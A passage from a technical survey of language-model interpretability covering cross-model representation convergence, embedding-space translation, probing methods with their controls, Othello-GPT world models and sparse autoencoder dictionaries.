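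Interventions support this division. When Verma and colleagues took the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that are specific to Hindi in its native script and replaced their activity with their average activity on English text, the model switched to fluent English. The same replacement in neurons active for both scripts changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 5%. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with separate mechanisms for producing each one.

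A whole activation therefore doesn't meet the requirement that the same content always produce the same state. Part of the activation may come close to meeting it, but researchers would have to separate that part from the features that encode language, script and grammar.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Different models have different coordinates and often different widths, so we can't subtract one model's activation from another's. But we can check whether inputs that are neighbours in one model are also neighbours in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to support the conjecture that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.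 In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and larger models would recover more of the reality behind them.

Their measure works on pairs such as photographs and captions. For each pair, it finds the $k$ photographs nearest to the pair's photograph in a vision model and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in a language model. The pair's score is the number of other pairs that appear in both lists, divided by $k$, so two pairs in common with $k = 10$ gives 0.2. The final score is the average over all pairs. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. They suggested that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do many things. They also saw a limit to convergence, because one kind of data can lack information that another contains. Touch, for example, can convey an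 object's shape but not its colour.

The evidence for convergence weakened once researchers corrected the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that measures comparing all distances at once give positive scores even to unrelated random data, and that these scores rise with the width of the models. Deeper models gain a further advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions 200 times and found the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

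$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and anything below 0.4 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure of overall geometry, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore share more nearest neighbours with vision models, but the researchers found little evidence that distances also match. They call this weaker claim about neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Shared neighbours don't imply a shared coordinate system, since one can bend and stretch a space considerably without changing which points are nearest to each other.

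Researchers also disagree about what the representations are supposed to converge on, and different similarity measures give inconsistent results, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers one precise version of the convergence claim for JEPAs, networks trained to predict the vector for one view of something from the vector for another. If two kinds of data depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it, the learned representations coincide up to a rotation. Captions and photographs meet these conditions only approximately, because a caption omits most of what a photograph shows.

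The same work suggests that scale matters less than training method and data. A text JEPA with 33 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 50 million web images, scored 0.125 on the benchmark of Huh and colleagues, which means that only one neighbour in eight is shared. That score matched those of the language model Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. When trained on captions from the photo site Flickr instead, the JEPA scored only 0.034.

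### Translating between embedding spaces

Agreement between models that process only text is easier to demonstrate. An *embedding model* turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Researchers had already found that a rotation relates the word vectors of different languages, and that they could compute it without any translated words. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to embeddings of whole texts with a method called vec2vec.

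Suppose someone steals a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. They can make vectors for other texts with their own model, but they have no matching pairs to learn a translation between the two spaces. They can still compare the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. If texts about football, cookery and law form clusters at similar relative positions in both clouds, only some ways of laying one cloud over the other will line the clusters up. The method depends on irregularities that the two spaces share, because if both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well.

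In vec2vec, small networks called adapters convert vectors from each space into a common one and back again. Training puts four demands on them:

- A second network, which learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- A vector converted to the common space and back should be unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return to its starting point.
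- Translation should preserve the similarities between texts.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million text passages. They then gave it new vectors and checked whether each translation was closer to the correct target than to 8,191 others. It was for 82% to 100% of texts when the two models were built on different underlying networks. Three of the models shared an underlying design, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation, so only the results for the other pairs are very informative.

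The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 in these tests, but this average is a poor measure of success. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, vec2vec and an older matching method both reached 0.83, yet vec2vec found the right target for 84% of texts and the older method found it for none. Vectors in such spaces can all point in broadly similar directions, so a translation can be close to its target but even closer to many wrong ones.

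The translators were trained on Wikipedia passages and search queries. On other material, such as medical records, their accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from zero to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. It needed plenty of data too. For one pair, 50,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave 1%. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), does the same alignment with linear transformations.

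Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence for a stronger Platonic hypothesis, restricted to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. This restriction helps reconcile vec2vec with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who compared vision models with language models. It also limits what we can infer from vec2vec about a language model's internal states. Embedding models are trained to place similar texts close together, which favours a common geometry, whereas the middle layers of a language model are not directly trained to do this.

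### Do models share their coordinate axes?

Two models could have the same geometry but unrelated axes. A test in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are not entirely arbitrary. Many researchers have assumed that they are, because rotating the residual stream need not change a model's output.

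They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and recorded each coordinate's average value for each sentence. They used some of the sentences to compare the other models with Pythia-160M, matching every coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other. They then measured the correlation of the matched coordinates on held-out sentences, applied a random rotation to one model, and repeated the procedure.

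A small example shows why rotating one model tests the axes. Suppose that two models each have two coordinates, one for a sentence's formality and one for its length, and that these properties are unrelated and vary equally. The matched coordinates correlate at 1. After we rotate one model by 45°, each of its coordinates mixes formality and length equally, and the best match falls to 0.71, even though the distances between sentences haven't changed. If the original axes had been random mixtures, another random rotation would make no difference to the match on average.

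In the real models, matched coordinates had a correlation of 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The highest correlation, 0.30, was between two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting weights, but rotation reduced it by about the same amount.

De Varda and colleagues also tested how closely the axes match human brain activity. Volunteers had read the same sentences in a scanner, and the researchers matched model coordinates to small regions of the brain's language network. In one experiment, the average correlation across all the regions was 0.036 after random rotation, 0.047 with the native axes and 0.067 with the best rotation an optimiser found. In another, the corresponding averages were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057. These values are tiny, partly because the recordings are noisy. The same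 region's responses to the same sentences barely correlated from one session to the next.

The third comparison was with properties that linguists and psychologists had already labelled.

| Property | What a coordinate would have to track | Gain of native axes over random ones | Correlation with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 0.68 |
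| Syntax | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Categories | that caterpillars are insects and not gems | 0.046 | 0.59 |
| Senses | how strongly a word relates to sight, touch and so on | 0.054 | 0.60 |
| Emotion | how pleasant, arousing or controllable a thing is | 0.032 | 0.60 |

The best rotation also beat the native axes by a wide margin for every model in the model-to-model comparison. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random axes but far from the best available.

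One rotation, fitted to all the properties at once, did about as well as separate rotations for each. But the properties require only 23 axes between them, and even the smallest of these models has 768. A rotation can put an axis near each of 23 directions if they are roughly perpendicular, and the properties don't determine where the hundreds of other axes go. The result therefore doesn't show that the models have a natural coordinate system that their native axes only approximate. Fitting the rotation also required the labels, so it can't be used to discover what else a model represents.

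### Why some axes could be privileged

Operations that act on each coordinate separately depend on which way the axes point. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the axes so that one of them points along the original vector, its coordinates become $(1.41, 0)$, and the function doesn't change them. This dependence gives MLP neurons their privileged basis, but it can't explain favoured axes in the residual stream.

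The training procedure might favour those axes instead. Most language models learn with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient (the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases). If the gradient for two weights is $(3, 1)$, ordinary gradient descent moves them in proportion to 3 and 1, whichever axes we use. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is $(3.16, 0)$, Adam moves only the first weight, which is a different direction in the original space. Learning with Adam therefore depends on the axes, even when the network's output doesn't.

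De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause a few MLP neurons to supply most of the input to a given residual coordinate, which would then take on their pattern of responses. They have not tested this, but it is consistent with when the advantage of the native axes appears. In five sizes of Pythia, that advantage was close to zero before training and grew to between 0.009 and 0.017 by the end, so most of it comes from learning. The native axes also make it easier to read linguistic properties from a small number of coordinates. The advantage also appeared in Mamba, which has no attention, so attention can't be the cause.

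### Agreement and readability

An axis can recur in many models without having a clear meaning to people. For example, two models could each have a coordinate that rises for both academic citations and Korean text. These coordinates would match perfectly, but they would both be polysemantic. Conversely, an autoencoder may find a feature with a clear meaning in one training run and miss it in the next.

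Agreement between models is still useful when somebody already has a method for reconstructing text from one model's vectors, because the common geometry lets them reuse it on an unknown model. Jha and colleagues translated an unknown model's vectors for emails from the energy company Enron into the space of a familiar model, then applied an existing reconstruction method. For some pairs of models, the reconstructed text revealed information, including names and dates, about as many as 80% of the emails.

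## What can probes read from an activation, and does the model use it?

The most direct way to check whether an activation contains a known property is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the property from the activation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. They take sentences in which people have tagged every word, run them through the model and store the activation $h$ at each word. A linear probe computes

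$$p(\text{tag}\mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where the matrix $W$ has a row of weights for each tag and $b$ has a constant for each. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct tags as probable as possible, and leaves the language model alone. If the row for "noun" is $(1,-1)$, the row for "verb" is $(-1,1)$ and $b$ is zero, the activation $(2,1)$ gives scores of 1 and −1, so the probe considers "noun" 88% likely. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. For a numerical property, such as a date, the probe is a regression, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained, $R^2$.

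### What a high score is worth

If an activation identifies the current word exactly, a powerful probe can learn any property of words from it, even one that the model never computes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

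| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large one can memorise almost anything, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because the word itself is easier to read from the first.

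Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, because each word has only one tag, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Limiting the size of the probe also changes what is tested. Lee and colleagues explain that a flexible probe gives a better estimate of whether the information is there at all, while a linear probe tests whether it is there in linear form.

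Random tags also can't reveal that the input text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, which is the best score obtainable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score obtainable from the whole input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

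With a ceiling of 1, a score of 0.8 covers half the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.6, but none of it if the floor is 0.8.

Some well-known results look weaker by this standard. Researchers had read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg got 92% to 98% from short word sequences in the same conversations, which were written to reveal those attributes. Probes for whether a statement is true did better. Garg's text-only classifier, trained on comparisons of numbers, did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

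Current work designs controls to test for the shortcut that seems most likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have predicted success just by detecting an activation's position in the text and outputting the usual success rate there. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls.

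### Removing the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information to test whether a model uses it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations and projected out the directions the probe relied on. They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

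| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's word accuracy before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT needs information about parts of speech to predict words, but apparently not about where phrases start, although a probe can read both from its activations. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the phrase information. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy on a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions, though six is a small sample.

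Their method can remove too much. It removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase the grammatical relations between words, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than this method in two of three cases, and that two newer methods passed the same check. The finding about phrases is more reliable, because removing too much can't explain a lack of damage.

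### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "A4", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves was wrong only 0.02% of the time, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

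Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a non-linear probe may have computed the board from the moves itself. The poor result on the untrained network is some evidence against this, and interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was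 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these new labels, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

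Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. If the activation stores $m$ and $t$ as two directions, a linear probe for colour computes $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black.

- For the two black cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the results add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive.
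- For the two white cases, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the results also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative.

No choice of weights works, but a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ correctly. The non-linear probe probably converted the model's coordinates into the ones the researchers had chosen.

The model's coordinates also suit its task better, because it predicts moves for both players and, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs are the player's own. Editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activation at every layer, which left an average of 0.10 wrong or missing moves, about as few as the earlier method.

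Garg later calculated that, in this case, knowing only who placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour is enough to get 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scores below this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks those changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

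The result has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven language models trained on the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. In one experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled. The directions for corresponding squares had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but the best rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network therefore represented the same position in two forms related by a rotation, which a canonical form would have to treat as equal.

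The board representation doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the model may combine several methods.

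### Choosing what to look for

The network used different labels from black and white, which had seemed natural to people. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", so a failed linear probe may only show that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Sometimes there may be no single right choice. They imagine a network that stores the squared distance between two objects to compute gravity. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

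A probe also can't find a property that nobody has thought to label. Nanda and colleagues found directions in Othello-GPT that represent which discs have just changed colour, which probes for the colour of each square would not have revealed. Subtracting these directions changed the predicted moves, so the model uses them.

### Why a readable property may be unused

Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation controls whether a model refuses a request, and that the second contains a less noisy copy of the same information that no later layer uses. A probe trained to predict refusal will rely mostly on the second coordinate. The probe will be accurate, but changing the activation along the probe's direction will have little effect on refusals. Joshi and colleagues describe another possibility, in which an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activation and the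 refusal. In their view, an accurate probe justifies the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

In recent models, information that can be read from an activation sometimes has little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a word's broader category could be read from activations and whether editing it changed the predicted word. Both worked fairly well in two Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable, but editing it had only a weak effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) reports that the dictionary features most aligned with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. The simplest test of whether a model uses a direction is to add or remove it. A stricter test swaps a variable's value between two runs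 and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

### Rebuilding activations from named properties

A probe's accuracy also doesn't say how much of the activation the property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activation from a set of named properties instead of the other way round. Its score is the share of variation that it fails to explain,

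$$\text{unexplained variance} = 1 - R^2.$$

A property's contribution is the rise in unexplained variance when the probe is refitted without that property. For example, if the full set of properties leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 45% without the speaker's identity and to 60% without the speech sounds, then the speech sounds contribute four times as much as the speaker's identity (20 percentage points compared with 5).

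This method can give the opposite result to ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but the sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker did. In the top layers of a version trained further to recognise speakers, the speaker's identity explained almost everything. Removing the speech sounds from those layers made hardly any difference, although an ordinary probe could still detect them. In BERT, words and grammar each contributed something that the other couldn't replace, and words contributed more.

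These comparisons depend on how the researchers describe each property. They described words with 100 numbers, and in wav2vec2 the contribution of words fell to 57% of its original size when they used only 25. They also observed activations without changing them, so the method doesn't show whether the model uses these properties either. A direction that accounts for little of the variation can still strongly affect the output.

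### Reading combinations of concepts

An ordinary probe returns one label at a time. It might report that "Mexico" and "peso" are present without showing that the peso belongs to Mexico. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, translate an activation into a code that can express such links. Each of 2,996 concepts has its own random list of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. To link two concepts, one multiplies their lists entry by entry. With only four entries, for example:

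$$\text{Mexico} = (1,-1,1,-1), \quad \text{peso} = (1,1,-1,-1), \quad \text{Mexico}\odot\text{peso} = (1,-1,-1,1).$$

Multiplying the result by "Mexico" again gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which is "peso". Several links can be stored as their sum. Multiplying the sum by "Mexico" gives "peso" plus noise, and with 4,096 entries the noise is usually small enough that the answer is still identifiable.

Bronzini and colleagues trained a network with at least 55 million parameters to turn activations into this code. The training texts were analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", and the correct code included the missing word. They tested the network on the same pairs in a different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Across six language models, it recovered the missing word 83% of the time. It found no concepts in about 90% of mathematical analogies, compared with 1% of those about word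 endings.

Llama 4 Scout ranked the correct word first in only 8% of cases, partly because it often predicted a space instead. The probe's success may mean that the model encodes the answer but fails to produce it, as Bronzini and colleagues suggest, or the probe may be supplying the answer itself. Its training data paired "Mexico" with "peso" many times, so it may need only "Mexico" and the type of relation from the activation. Their controls used shuffled activations and unrelated concepts, which don't rule this out. Training the probe on random pairs of countries and currencies, similar to Hewitt and Liang's approach, would be a better test.

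They also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions about short passages. After the model answered, the concepts read from its activations were 4.8% less similar to those in the question overall, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. This fits their suggestion that the model loses track of the question, but is only a correlation. The main method translates activations into the code but not back, so they can't use it to test the idea by editing the code.

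### How close probes come to a canonical form

Probes are readable because people choose the labels in advance, although a label may not describe what the probe detects. They are often editable, as in Othello, but researchers need to test this in each case. They offer no evidence that a property is atomic, since one can train a probe for "blue square" as easily as for "blue".

Many different probes can read the same property from the same activations. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 successive sets of directions from BERT's activations to stop linear probes from reading parts of speech.

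Probes fall furthest short on completeness. Even the near-perfect Othello probe leaves most of the activation undescribed. It chooses among three labels for each of 64 squares, and each choice depends only on two differences between the labels' scores, so at most 128 of the activation's 512 dimensions can affect its answers. Describing the rest requires either more labels or a method that doesn't start from labels.

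## Do sparse dictionaries find the basic units of a model's state?

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, without using labels. It describes each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. If models store concepts as overlapping directions, a good dictionary might be the list of those concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

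An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $f$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary feature. In the simplest design, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

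$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, charges for every unit of strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

Suppose that activations have two entries and that the dictionary has three features. The encoder measures the activation along each direction and subtracts 0.2. For the activation $(2.5, 1.2)$, this gives:

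| Feature | Direction | Measurement | Minus 0.2 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Einstein | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cookery | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.46 | −2.66 | 0 |

With $b_{\text{dec}}$ at zero, the decoder adds $2.3\times(1,0)$ and $1.0\times(0,1)$ to get $(2.3, 1.0)$, so the squared error is 0.08. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the penalty is $0.4\times3.3 = 1.32$ and the loss is 1.40. Strengths of 2.5 and 1.2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the larger penalty would raise the loss to 1.48. Training with this penalty therefore makes the strengths too small.

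Newer designs avoid the problem. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number kept per input across a batch. JumpReLU sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues studied eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. On average, only 35 to 44 features were active on each token.

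### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. Researchers label each feature the way they label neurons, from the texts on which it is most active. Dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels.

A second model can then test the descriptions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. Another copy of the model received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify that half. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. In other tests, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, or judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it.

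The choice of test texts affects the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen fragments than on a mixture that included the strongest examples. The dictionary features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers.

### What researchers hoped for in 2023 and 2024

The first results were encouraging. In 2023, researchers found features in small transformers for DNA sequences and legal terms, among others. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's "true features". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

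One difficulty in the same work is that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which split into three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found features for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary lacked. A larger dictionary might therefore be filling gaps in a smaller one, or just dividing the same content more finely.

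### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues devised a method called *stitching* to distinguish these possibilities. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of features, so one can add a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary missed. If it rises, the smaller dictionary probably covers that information. For example, if both dictionaries contain a "French" feature and the activation has 2 units of French, the combined reconstruction has 4.

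Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared directions instead. For GPT-2, they classed a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This cutoff predicts the effect on the error fairly well.

By this rule, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features were new compared with the 768-feature dictionary. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smaller dictionary closely resembled it. On texts where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Adding all the new features to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

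The remaining features resembled ones already in the smaller dictionary. Adding them made the reconstruction worse, so Leask and colleagues instead used them to replace their counterparts, which usually reduced the number of active features. By alternating additions and swaps, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. Larger dictionaries therefore capture information that smaller ones miss and also describe the information they share in finer detail.

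This shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but stitching can't show that any dictionary is complete. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304 and was still falling at the last doubling, and no size stood out as the right one.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller one. The coloured shapes from the definition of "atomic" show why, since a dictionary can describe them with either six simple features or nine combined ones.

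Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. SAEs normally keep every dictionary direction at length 1, so the combined feature points along $(\text{blue}+\text{square})/\sqrt2$ and needs a strength of $\sqrt2$ to reproduce the activation.

| Dictionary | Features | Active for a blue square | Sum of strengths | Error | Loss |
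|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | $2\lambda$ |
| Combined | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined one always has a lower loss. The gap is even larger if the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, with a penalty of $2\lambda$ for the simple dictionary and $\lambda$ for the combined one. The simple dictionary does better only when there isn't room for all nine combined features. Twenty colours and twenty shapes would need 40 simple features or 400 combined ones, so a larger dictionary can hold more combinations.

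The directions in the combined dictionary still reflect the simple concepts. Those for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share a colour, while those for "blue square" and "red circle" have a similarity of zero. One could therefore look for the simple concepts by studying how the dictionary's directions overlap.

### Taking features apart

Leask and colleagues trained *meta-SAEs* on a dictionary's directions instead of on a model's activations. They learned 2,304 meta-features from the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active for each direction. The direction for "Einstein" split into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for "rugby" split into parts that included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

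In a test of these decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the meta-features active for one feature and tried to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right on 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options described random features, so a single meta-feature such as "science" might often have been enough to identify a feature such as Einstein. The test would be harder if the wrong options were more similar to the right one, such as Marie Curie for Einstein.

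The meta-features explained 55% of the variance of the dictionary's directions, so the "Einstein" direction may include something specific to Einstein that none of the meta-features captures. The meta-features resemble features that ordinary training finds. Replacing them with the closest features from a small ordinary dictionary, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

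These results are good evidence that many features in large dictionaries aren't atomic. The meta-features may not be atomic either, because their training also rewarded sparsity and could have produced combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. Even at a fixed size, training runs with different random seeds can give different dictionaries.

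### Splitting and absorption

Researchers use the term *feature splitting* when one broad feature becomes several narrower ones in a larger or sparser dictionary. "Mathematics" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting does little harm if a person can still recognise the pieces. One dictionary for the open model Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l.

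*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a more troublesome kind of splitting. A Gemma dictionary had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues tested which feature carried the spelling by having the model name the first letter of "short" and removing features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature hurt the answer far more than removing any other. They repeated the test after taking out the part of that feature along a linear probe's direction for "starts with S". Removing what was left no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

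This happens because combining features lowers the penalty, as with the blue square. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both features for the word incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single combined feature incurs $1.41\lambda$. The general feature is still useful for other words, so it stays in the dictionary but is inactive on this one. In an artificial test with four known concepts, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption occurred when one concept appeared only alongside another.

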